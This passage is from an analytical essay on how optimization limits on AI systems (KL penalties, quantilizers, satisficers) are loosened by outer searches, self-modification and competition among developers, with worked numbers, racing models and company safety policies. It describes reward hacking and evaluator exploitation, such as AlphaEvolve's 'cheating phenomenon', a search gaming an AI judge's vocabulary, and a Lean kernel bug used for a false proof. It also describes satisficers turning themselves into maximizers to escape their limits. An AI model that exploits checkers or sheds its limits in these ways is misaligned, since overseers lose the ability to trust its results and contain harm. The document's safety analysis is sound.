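The main difference is how visible the loosening is. The proposal's purpose was to raise the target, and anyone who read it could object, as Jermyn did. Refreshing a reference model can look like a technical detail of the training run. The limit also loosens, without any special setting, when a developer trains in several stages and uses each stage's starting model as that stage's reference. To judge how strict the limit is, an outsider therefore needs to know which model is the reference, as well as the value of β.

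### What the penalty protected

Moya and colleagues work out what a fixed reference guarantees. If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient of the penalized objective, the divergence can never exceed (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the share of answers that the verifier accepted at the start. A second inequality turns this into a limit on loopholes. If K is the divergence, the probability of a wrong answer that the verifier accepts can change by at most

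$$\sqrt{K/2}.$$

The guarantee holds, but it limits almost nothing at the settings in use. With half the answers passing at the start and β at 0.04, the divergence may reach 12.5. The formula then allows a probability to change by up to 2.5, although no probability can change by more than 1. A trick that the reference model uses in one answer out of a thousand could appear in every answer at a divergence of only 6.9. β would have to be 25 for the two bounds together to limit the change to ten percentage points, and at that value the exact solution raises the pass rate only from 50% to about 51%.

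Even a strict penalty limits only how much the model changes, not the direction of the change. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two versions of a task in which the verifier accepts the same answers. In the first version, some of these answers are correct and the rest are loopholes. The second version swaps the two groups. The rewards, the reference model and the penalty are identical in both, so training produces the same model. If training makes loopholes rarer in the first version, it makes correct answers rarer in the second. Therefore, no penalty that depends only on the model, its reference and the verifier can guarantee fewer loopholes while preserving correct answers. Such a guarantee requires further information about which answers are correct.

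The drift penalty can even do harm when training has made the model more likely than its reference to give correct answers, because pulling the model towards the reference then brings back some loopholes.

Still, the penalty can prevent loopholes from spreading among the accepted answers. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations without a penalty, 30% of the accepted answers were loopholes at the start. Correctness rose for a while and then fell as the loopholes spread, even though the verifier's reward kept rising. When the initial share was 10%, correctness and reward improved together. With a fixed reference and any positive β, the exact solution would keep the loophole share at 30% in the first case, because it preserves the proportions among answers with equal rewards. This protection depends on the quality of the reference model. It also weakens if the developer refreshes the reference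 after loopholes have begun to spread, because the penalty then preserves the new, worse proportions.

A different failure can occur when rewards have no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed reward errors. For example, if the share of the reference model's outputs that score above x is 1/x², and the extreme scores are errors, then outputs that score above a million make up one in a trillion. If training moves 0.1% of the model's probability onto them, the average reward rises by at least about a thousand, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02.

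The trade-off is even better for outputs with more extreme scores. Moving one part in a million of the probability onto outputs that score above a trillion raises the average score by about a million, for a divergence of 0.00004. However high β is, some change of this kind raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. Nearly all of the model's outputs stay the same, so the true result is no better than the reference model's, and it is worse if the extreme outputs do harm. A quantilizer could make the first of these changes only if q were one in a billion or lower, because the change makes the chosen outputs a billion times as likely.

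This failure can't happen with pass-or-fail rewards, because no answer can score above 1. For the reasoning systems that dropped the penalty, the more relevant danger is that the verifier accepts wrong answers. A small β offers little protection against that, beyond keeping the accepted answers in roughly the same proportions as in the reference model's output.

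## Running a limited system inside a stronger search

A developer who refreshes the reference model loosens a training limit without changing β. Users can do something similar to a finished system by placing it inside an outer search, which runs the system many times, or in many steps, and selects among the results. Each run stays within its limit, but the search as a whole can select far more strongly than the limit allows in a single run.

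### Keeping the best of many runs

A quantilizer at q = 0.1 is at most 10 times as likely as its base distribution to produce any given action. Suppose a user runs it 100 times on the same task and keeps the result with the highest proxy score. This selection can make a result up to 100 times as likely as in a single run, and so up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. A single run of a quantilizer at q = 0.001 has the same limit. For n runs, the limit is n/q. In bits of selection, the quantilizer contributes 3.3 and the user adds 6.6, for a total of about 10.

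The chance of selecting a rare plan that outscores everything else comes close to this ceiling. If a single run of the quantilizer would seize a paint factory in one of every 100,000 jobs, choosing the highest-scoring plan from 100 runs would lead to a seizure in about one of every 1,000.

The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The four runs in the second row match the number of attempts that Codex offers.

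| Arrangement | Ceiling on expected hidden cost, as a multiple of the base's | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the base's average |
|---|---|---|
| One run at q = 0.1 | 10 | 1.75 |
| Best of 4 runs | 40 | 2.2 |
| Best of 100 runs | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| Best of 10,000 runs | 100,000 | 4.4 |

Selecting among many outputs weakens a drift penalty in the same way. If bounded rewards and the penalty together keep every output to at most 10 times its original probability, a user who keeps the best of 100 outputs raises that limit to 1,000 times. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that selection has a ceiling only while the number of draws stays fixed. The bound on drift grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, which is slow but has no limit. Selection still can't return anything that the underlying model would never produce, though for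 a language model this excludes very little.

The calculation assumes that the 100 runs are drafts and that the user carries out only one. If every run acts in the world, the hidden costs of the discarded runs count too. At q = 0.1, the 100 runs together can then cause up to 1,000 times the expected harm of one ordinary job, even if nobody selects among them.

An outer search can also revise a system's instructions. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic procedure revised the prompt and an AI judge scored the results. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed the judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's job was to identify defects, and it became no more precise at that. A revised prompt affects every later answer, unlike a single lucky draw. Limiting how many words may change would not help much, since one line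 can alter a model's behaviour more than a long addition does.

In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model writes variations on a program, an evaluator scores them, and the better ones become the starting point for the next round. If each round kept the best of ten variations, six rounds could make a particular line of programs a million times as likely as it would be without selection. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes a similar search, built on an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, and notes that AlphaEvolve's search needs no further training of the model. A penalty applied during training therefore does not affect how long the search runs.

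Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. They also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluator. For example, if a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked only a grid of points, the search could pass with a function that wasn't positive between those points. They don't report how often this happened, so their account shows that outer searches find loopholes but not how much more often than single runs do.

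### Limits that multiply from step to step

Most useful work takes many steps, and a limit on each step only weakly limits the whole. A system that always picks from the better half of its options makes no single choice more than twice as likely as the base distribution does, but over ten steps it can make a particular sequence of choices 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely. A language model that picks each word fragment this way can make a particular sequence of a hundred fragments about 10^30 times as likely.

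MIRI notes that Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and Taylor gives a small example. An agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer that applies q = 1/8 to each game separately names two numbers above 0.875. Such pairs make up 1/64 of the base distribution, so if all the hidden cost lies in them, the expected cost is 64 times the base's. A quantilizer that applies q = 1/8 to both games together picks from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These make up 1/8 of the base distribution, so the expected cost is at most 8 times the base's.

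The lower ceiling comes with a lower average total score. The average is 1.88 when the agent quantilizes each game alone and 1.67 when it quantilizes them together, compared with 1 for the base.

Whether the loss in performance is worth accepting depends on how the harm arises. If the harm from the two games adds up, as when a painter might spill paint on either of two jobs, quantilizing each game separately raises the expected total harm at most eightfold. The factor of 64 applies only when the harm comes from the combination of the two games.

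Taylor's other example shows how badly that assumption can fail. A trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and in the base each choice is equally likely. A computer elsewhere records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI, the computer starts it. No single trade is more than twice as likely as in the base, so an analyst who assumes that harm adds up would conclude that the system is at most twice as harmful as random trading. A system that chose each trade only on its own merits would not produce such a pattern. But every sequence of trades satisfies the cap of two, so the cap can't rule the pattern out.

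The next table compares three ways of limiting a ten-step task. Each step's score follows its own bell curve, and the total score is the sum of all ten.

| Where the limit applies | Ceiling for the whole task | Average total, in standard deviations of one step |
|---|---|---|
| Each step, at q = 0.1 | 10 billion | 17.5 |
| The whole plan, at q = 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Each step, at q = 0.79 | 10 | 3.6 |

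Limiting the whole plan is the more efficient way to get a low ceiling, since a plan can make up for a mediocre step with an excellent one. Limiting the plan could match the average of 17.5 with a ceiling of about 27 million, hundreds of times lower than the 10 billion in the first row. This is difficult in practice because the system has to draw complete plans from the base and rank them before it takes the first step. If something unexpected then happens and the system draws new plans and quantilizes again, the factors multiply again.

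Kosoy's version of quantilization applies one limit to a whole sequence of steps, but it counts hidden penalties separately for each state. It therefore misses harm that comes only from a pattern of steps, as in the trading example, unless each state's description includes the history that led to it.

### Systems that build stronger systems

A satisficer, rather than a user, may create the outer search by building a maximizer, or becoming one, to reach its threshold. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A maximizer's expected score on a given goal is at least as high as a satisficer's, so if a satisficer has an acceptable plan, handing that plan to a maximizer is acceptable too. This may also be the simpler option for a system that can edit itself.

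A reader supplied a case in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected 9 paperclips from a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 or moves on to a second stage, where the host offers 9 and, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, below her target. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for 10 in the second stage, which would raise her expected total to exactly 9.

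In several replies to Armstrong, readers dispute how general this is. One argues that Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, because she could plan to refuse the 9. She would then be acting like a maximizer anyway. Another reader gives her a goal on which 10 paperclips are worth no more than 9, so she gains nothing by becoming a maximizer. But a system that maximizes the probability of meeting such a goal has reason to guard its surplus, as the pink-car painter has reason to guard its spare cars.

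A quantilizer is in a better position, because its plans must also be reasonably common in the base distribution. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if that step would be bizarre under its base distribution. If people would hand a job to an unrestrained maximizer once in a billion jobs, a quantilizer at q = 0.1 does so at most once in 100 million. If an outer search chooses among 100 runs, the bound rises to once in a million.

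Programmers, however, routinely delegate to optimizers. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used for most of their problems, AlphaEvolve's language model writes programs that search for a mathematical object instead of writing down the object directly. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and may examine millions of candidates. A quantile setting on the language model would restrict which program it writes. If that program then keeps the best of a million candidates, it adds about 20 bits of selection that are not reflected in q. This extra selection is harmless when the candidates are packings of circles, but it would matter if they were plans for dealing with people.

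A designer could exclude from the base every plan that creates a maximizer, but would then have to define "maximizer". A program that sorts flights by price and returns the cheapest is a maximizer in a small way. In many routines, taking the top result is as easy to program as taking a random good one, so a strict ban would rule out a lot of normal software.

The same gap appears when a limited system improves itself. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that a quantilizer has "no special reason" to keep its quantile rule when it modifies itself or builds new agents. Human programmers seldom put a quantile limit into the agents they write, so if the quantilizer's base is their work, a typical high-scoring successor will lack one. Even if every successor copies the rule, the limit loosens with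 each generation when each takes its predecessor's behaviour as its base, as it does when a developer retrains a model on its own best outputs.

Demski and Garrabrant see a related risk in a proposal to build a capable system from many copies of a small, trusted agent. The copies are arranged in a tree, and each splits its problem into parts for others to solve. With so much computing power available, the small agent could set up a brute-force search without recognizing the danger. We could then infer little about how powerful the whole system is from the fact that each copy is weak.

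### Ten thousand agents on one problem

People already run outer searches at very large scale. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal system showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without bound, when a smooth force drives the fluid. About 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in about 88 hours. Formalizing and checking it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, took another 17 hours.

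OpenAI gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. Some tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. A smaller group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution as a starting point. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Partway through, it switched the agents to a newer version of the model.

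OpenAI does not describe these agents as having an optimization limit, so the result is evidence of demand for outer search, not of a limit failing. It does indicate how much outer search a limit inside each agent would have to withstand. If each of the 10,000 agents had been a quantilizer at q = 0.1, and one judge had kept the best result, the ceiling would have been 100,000. Passing on the best ideas adds more rounds of selection, each of which multiplies the ceiling again.

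The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems they tried. The software developer Simon Willison estimated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI used a different model whose costs it has not published. Few users can spend that much, but small searches are cheap. On one of their easier problems, Georgiev and colleagues beat the published record most cheaply by running a weak model many times, for a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the weak model could not find the most elaborate constructions. They also found, using between 2 and 20 parallel threads, that more threads reached good results sooner but cost more in total. A user in a hurry therefore has a reason to widen the search even when a narrower one would eventually succeed.

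### When the outer judge is better than the inner one

The ceiling of 1,000 describes the worst case, in which the outer judge prefers harmful results. The outcome is very different if the judge recognizes loopholes. Suppose one in five results from a quantilizer is a loophole that outscores all honest work on the proxy. If the user keeps the best of 100 results by the same proxy, the winner is almost certain to be a loophole. If the user's judge rejects every loophole, the extra runs only improve the chance of finding good work. OpenAI's search ended with a judge of this kind, a checker that rejects invalid proofs however convincing they look.

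On hard tasks, even a small error rate in the judge can mean that most accepted results are loopholes. Suppose the judge accepts every correct result and 1% of loopholes, and the user runs the system until the judge accepts something. If 80% of results are correct and 20% are loopholes, only about 0.25% of accepted results are loopholes. If one result in 10,000 is correct and 20% are still loopholes, the share is about 95%. More runs raise the chance that the judge accepts something but don't change these shares.

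Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had language models write Python programs, kept the programs that passed a standard set of tests, and ran those on a much larger hidden set. The programs kept from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Some of the models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, no matter how many attempts they made.

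They then gave a correct program a value of 1 and assigned various penalties to a faulty one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. For weak models with a high enough penalty on errors, it was zero. Harder problems take more attempts, and their passing programs are more likely to be wrong. The models are old, but this reasoning applies to any model working near the limit of its ability with a judge that makes mistakes.

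Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as judges that never accept a wrong answer, but the proof checker Lean accepted one in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture holds that repeating a certain simple rule brings every positive whole number down to 1. According to extracts from the developers' account, posted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the file exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the small core program that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean's release notes (2026) warn that a malicious program could have used the flaw to prove any theorem. The developers published a fix an hour after receiving the formal report.

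The usual safeguard is to run a second checker written by someone else. A June presentation from Lean (2026) lists several and explains that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single checker would catch. Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside checker, by using a second, unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developers had carried over that part of the design. Checkers that share parts of their design therefore add less protection than the same number of independent ones, and a search that keeps whatever passes all of them will favour the errors they have in common.

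This episode shows that a search can defeat even a very good judge, but not how often ordinary attempts at a proof would do so. The forum post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* sets terms for a bet on that question. The bet concerns a significant result whose flawed proof passes Lean's checks and survives at least 48 hours of discussion among experienced users. The flaw could be a bug or a formal statement that differs subtly from the theorem people meant. Even a perfect checker would miss the second kind, which is an ordinary gap between a proxy goal and a true goal.

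A proof checker also checks only the proof. OpenAI's agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and Lean would have accepted a valid proof whatever they had done to find it. OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation to control the agents' conduct. This resembles the car painter, which may search for the best finish in a million but must choose its conduct from the top tenth. Hard search over the product can be justified when a reliable external checker tests the result, but conduct during the search still needs a limit or some other protection.

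### Where a limit would have to sit

A limit covers the whole arrangement only if it applies to the final choice. If the number of independent runs is fixed, a developer can choose q to meet a given ceiling. For example, a ceiling of 1,000 allows 100 runs at q = 0.1. But no value of q can meet that ceiling with 10,000 runs, because even taking the best of 10,000 draws straight from the base has a ceiling of 10,000. The outer search itself must then be limited, for instance by choosing at random among the ten best results.

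Under the bell curve, choosing at random among the top ten results instead of keeping the best reduces the average score only from 3.85 to about 3.37 standard deviations. The loss is much larger when, on average, one draw in 10,000 solves the problem and the rest are worthless. Keeping the best result then succeeds 63% of the time, while choosing among the top ten succeeds about 10% of the time. People often run 10,000 attempts because their task is of this kind. If a reliable checker can identify the solution, few users would accept a rule that discards it nine times out of ten.

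The limited system can't enforce such a rule, because it receives each request separately and has no record of which outputs the user keeps. The company that runs the model could count requests, but a user can spread them over several accounts or use a model whose weights are public. The company could also fix the random draw for each task, so that repeating a request returns the same answer. But a user could reword the request to get a different answer, and honest users would lose the second attempt that often corrects an ordinary mistake.

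A rule can also apply when the search accepts a result. *EPOCH* (2026) describes a search system with an "evidence contract", which governs which candidates the search may keep as discoveries and what support each claim needs. Rejected attempts remain available for later searching. Such a rule reduces performance only slightly when the evidence is easy to produce. It restricts what counts as a success but lets the search run as hard as before, so it protects only as well as the tests behind it. *EPOCH* leaves those tests to specialists in each field.

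Whichever rule a developer chooses, they have to test it in searches as large as the ones people will run. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of outputs can show that results will keep improving in searches larger than the set, and they advise against extrapolating a rising curve past that size. Safety tests on single runs of a limited system therefore provide almost no information about the best of 10,000 runs.

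When agents share their work, as OpenAI's did, there are no independent runs to count. A quantilizer would need a base distribution of entire projects and would pick at random from the best of them. At the prices Willison used, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost about 6.5 million dollars. Drawing ten such projects, the minimum for q = 0.1, would cost 65 million dollars, and the operator would discard nine. Expected harm could still be up to ten times that of an ordinary project with 10,000 unrestricted agents, and nobody has enough experience with such projects to know how large that is.

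## Whether competition leads developers and users to loosen limits

A developer who lowers a quantilizer's quantile setting, q, sees the benefit almost at once, but the added risk can stay hidden for a long time. Demski and Garrabrant describe the level of risk the operator accepts, which determines q, as "a knob to turn that will seemingly improve performance" until a failure that may be sudden. Tests at a strict setting may not reveal the added risk, because the system reaches the harmful options only when it selects harder. Tests reveal even less about plans that deliberately manipulate the score, since such a plan may include behaving well until testing ends.

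Suppose that the one-in-a-million plan to seize a paint factory outscores all others, and that scores follow a bell curve. A cautious developer runs 1,000 jobs at each setting and loosens the limit tenfold only if nothing goes wrong.

| Quantile setting q | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the base's average | Chance of at least one seizure in 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1% |
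| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | almost 100% |

A dozen jobs at each setting are enough to show the gain in average score. About 90% of the time, the developer gets through the first two settings without a seizure. The developer then has a record of 2,000 jobs without a seizure just before moving to a setting where one is more likely than not.

A satisficer's limit can loosen without anyone deciding to take more risk, because what counts as good enough depends on what rivals offer. Suppose two developers have the same base distribution, and the first starts at q = 0.1, averaging 1.75 standard deviations above the base mean. The second decides that its customers will accept nothing below this average and sets its threshold at 1.75, which only 4% of base actions reach. Its own average is then about 2.16, which becomes the first developer's new threshold. After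 four such steps, each meant only to match the competition, q has fallen to about 0.0023, and the ceiling on hidden cost has risen from 10 times the base's to more than 400 times.

### Models of racing developers

Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of this kind of pressure. In an early one, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precautions finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

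If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium takes a few lines to work out. When all teams take the same precautions, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

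$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n},$$

or at full precautions if this comes to more than 1. Precautions therefore fall as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. They increase with μ, because cutting corners helps less when capability decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1.

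| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because teams can then tell when cutting corners will help them win. When capabilities are public, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead takes precautions of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Adding teams increases the danger in every column, but it can reduce the danger when μ is large and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

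The race in this model also leaves the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives an expected payoff of 0.25 per team when there are two teams, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions.

An optimization limit corresponds to the precautions in the model when it makes a system less likely to win customers or reach a milestone first. The model probably overstates the pressure on ordinary products, because it has only one race and the winner gets everything. Teams in the model also can't respond to each other over time.

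*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models the race over time, as two rival states gradually learn how a technology works. In each period they can wait, deploy a version they understand well, or deploy a more powerful version that is more likely to cause a disaster for both. In the model, higher enmity never lowers the risk. A state that is far behind has little to gain from deploying the riskier version, and so does one that could live with its rival's victory. A hostile state that is only a little behind is the most willing to deploy it, and the shared risk falls if that state catches up. Even a careful leader may deploy early to pre-empt such a rival.

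People playing a simplified race show some of the same behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 paired participants. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices added to the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

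The study's preregistered predictions failed. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the opponent's last move. For a player who was level in the race and had previously played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

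This is modest evidence about companies, since the players were individuals in a short game. Each player's risk in the experiment also fell only on that player. The risks developers take fall partly on rivals and the public, so developers have less reason to be cautious than the players had.

### When cheaper safety pays for more performance

A safeguard that works better or reduces performance less may not make AI systems much safer if developers respond by taking more risk elsewhere, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model of this response by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the model, each company chooses a point on a curve that shows the highest performance available at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so the same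 performance becomes safer. Companies can keep that added safety or trade some of it for performance that helps them beat their rivals, and competition can lead them to trade all of it away.

The outcome depends on whether more performance is still affordable. If further performance is already too expensive, companies can't trade the extra safety for it, and risk falls. Oddly, this means small safety improvements help most with companies that care little about safety, because those companies are already at that point, while companies that have held back have room to take more risk. An improvement can even raise the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions.

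The same effect occurs with a quantilizer even without rivals. In the earlier bell-curve example, when the base's expected hidden cost k fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the q with the best guarantee fell from about 0.18 to about 0.003. The ceiling on expected harm, k/q, therefore fell by less than half, from about 0.54 to 0.30 standard deviations. The developer used most of the improvement in the base to select harder, and a rival would add a reason to select harder still.

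Once ordinary actions solve an all-or-nothing task often enough, developers can't improve performance by lowering q, so a cleaner base distribution delivers its full safety gain. Competition is most likely to undo that gain on the hard tasks where the limit still reduces performance.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) treats the trade-off as a tax on performance. In its model, the safety that a developer gets from spending X on it, at performance p, is

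$$s = A\,X^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta},$$

where A measures how productive the spending is, α sets the returns to spending and θ sets how quickly safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises. If α and θ are both 0.5, doubling performance with the same safety budget reduces safety by 29%, and the developer has to double the budget to keep safety where it was. At θ = 0 there is no tax, and competition over performance does not directly reduce safety.

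There is little evidence of risk compensation in AI. The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback may be an example. The training makes models more reliable, which may make companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would. This is plausible, but nobody knows what companies would have released without the training.

### Two developers and one limit

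A small example shows how costly a limit can be before a developer is better off dropping it. Two developers sell similar systems in a market worth $100 billion a year. Both use a limit that reduces performance by a share d. Customers divide their spending in proportion to performance raised to a power m, so a high m means that a small lead wins many customers. If one developer drops the limit and the other keeps it, the first one's share of the market rises from a half to

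$$\frac{1}{1+(1-d)^m}.$$

Dropping the limit also costs the developer an expected $5 billion a year through accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. The same accidents cost the rival another $5 billion by damaging trust in the whole industry. The developer has no reason to drop the limit on its own if the extra revenue is below $5 billion a year.

| Customers' sensitivity, m | Extra revenue from dropping a limit that costs 10% of performance | Largest performance loss at which each developer keeps the limit |
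|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.6 billion | 18% |
| 5 | $12.9 billion | 3.9% |
| 10 | $24.1 billion | 2.0% |

The same limit can therefore be stable in one market and not in another. In the earlier paint example, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 scored about 21% below a near-maximizer when ordinary jobs varied widely, but only about 3.5% below when they varied little. At m = 5, the developers would keep the limit only when jobs varied little.

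With m = 5 and a limit that reduces performance by 10%, a developer that drops the limit gains $12.9 billion in revenue and loses $5 billion, for a net gain of $7.9 billion. It gains the same revenue if its rival has already dropped the limit, because it wins back the customers it lost. Both developers therefore drop the limit and again split the market evenly, but each is $10 billion a year worse off than when both kept it.

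This outcome changes if each developer can see what the other does. Suppose one developer drops its limit, and its rival notices after a year and does the same. The first developer gains $7.9 billion in that year and loses $10 billion in every later one, so it does better to keep the limit if it expects the competition to last at least two years and have no fixed end date. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter the developer if a one-year lead decides the contest, or if the rival doesn't notice the change. A rival can easily overlook a lower q, since it is a number in a private program.

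A developer bases this decision on the loss it expects, even if the real one is different. A developer that has seen 2,000 jobs finish without a problem may put its expected loss at $1 billion instead of $5 billion. At m = 5, it would then drop any limit that reduces performance by more than about 0.8%.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much each of these forces matters when companies choose how fast to develop AI. In the model, three companies each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making systems more capable. Each wants to win a commercial prize and counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

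Removing the contest for the prize before removing the shared danger closes over 90% of that gap. In the reverse order, the contest accounts for less of the gap, and its average share over the two orders is 65%. These results depend on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce the assumed speed. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share drops to 44%. The model also holds safety spending fixed, so it describes the pressure to go faster more directly than the pressure to loosen a limit.

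### What developers have done with costly safeguards

No frontier developer has announced that it uses a quantilizer, so there is no record of such a developer keeping or loosening that kind of limit under pressure. The closest technical case is the removal of the KL penalty, which developers justified on performance grounds and never described as giving up a safety measure. Company safety policies are a more direct record of how competition affects restraint, although they govern whether to train or release a model, not how hard it searches.

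Anthropic's policy has changed the most clearly. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the requirement to pause. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in its explanation to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

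Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It adds that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so Anthropic loosened the commitment in anticipation of pressure, before restraint had caused it to fall behind.

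An appendix makes some commitments conditional on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
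| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover the case the racing models describe, in which competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in that case, though Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases outside the table. The second commitment works like the agreement in the two-developer example, since each company keeps its safeguards as long as it can see that the others do. This requires strong evidence, which is hard to get when most safeguards are private.

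These clauses may already matter. The policy ties "highly capable" to a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

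OpenAI and Google DeepMind made allowances for competitors' behavior in their policies earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of the protocols could depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Such clauses can keep a developer from making sacrifices that achieve nothing, but they also let one developer's weak safeguards become a reason for others to weaken theirs.

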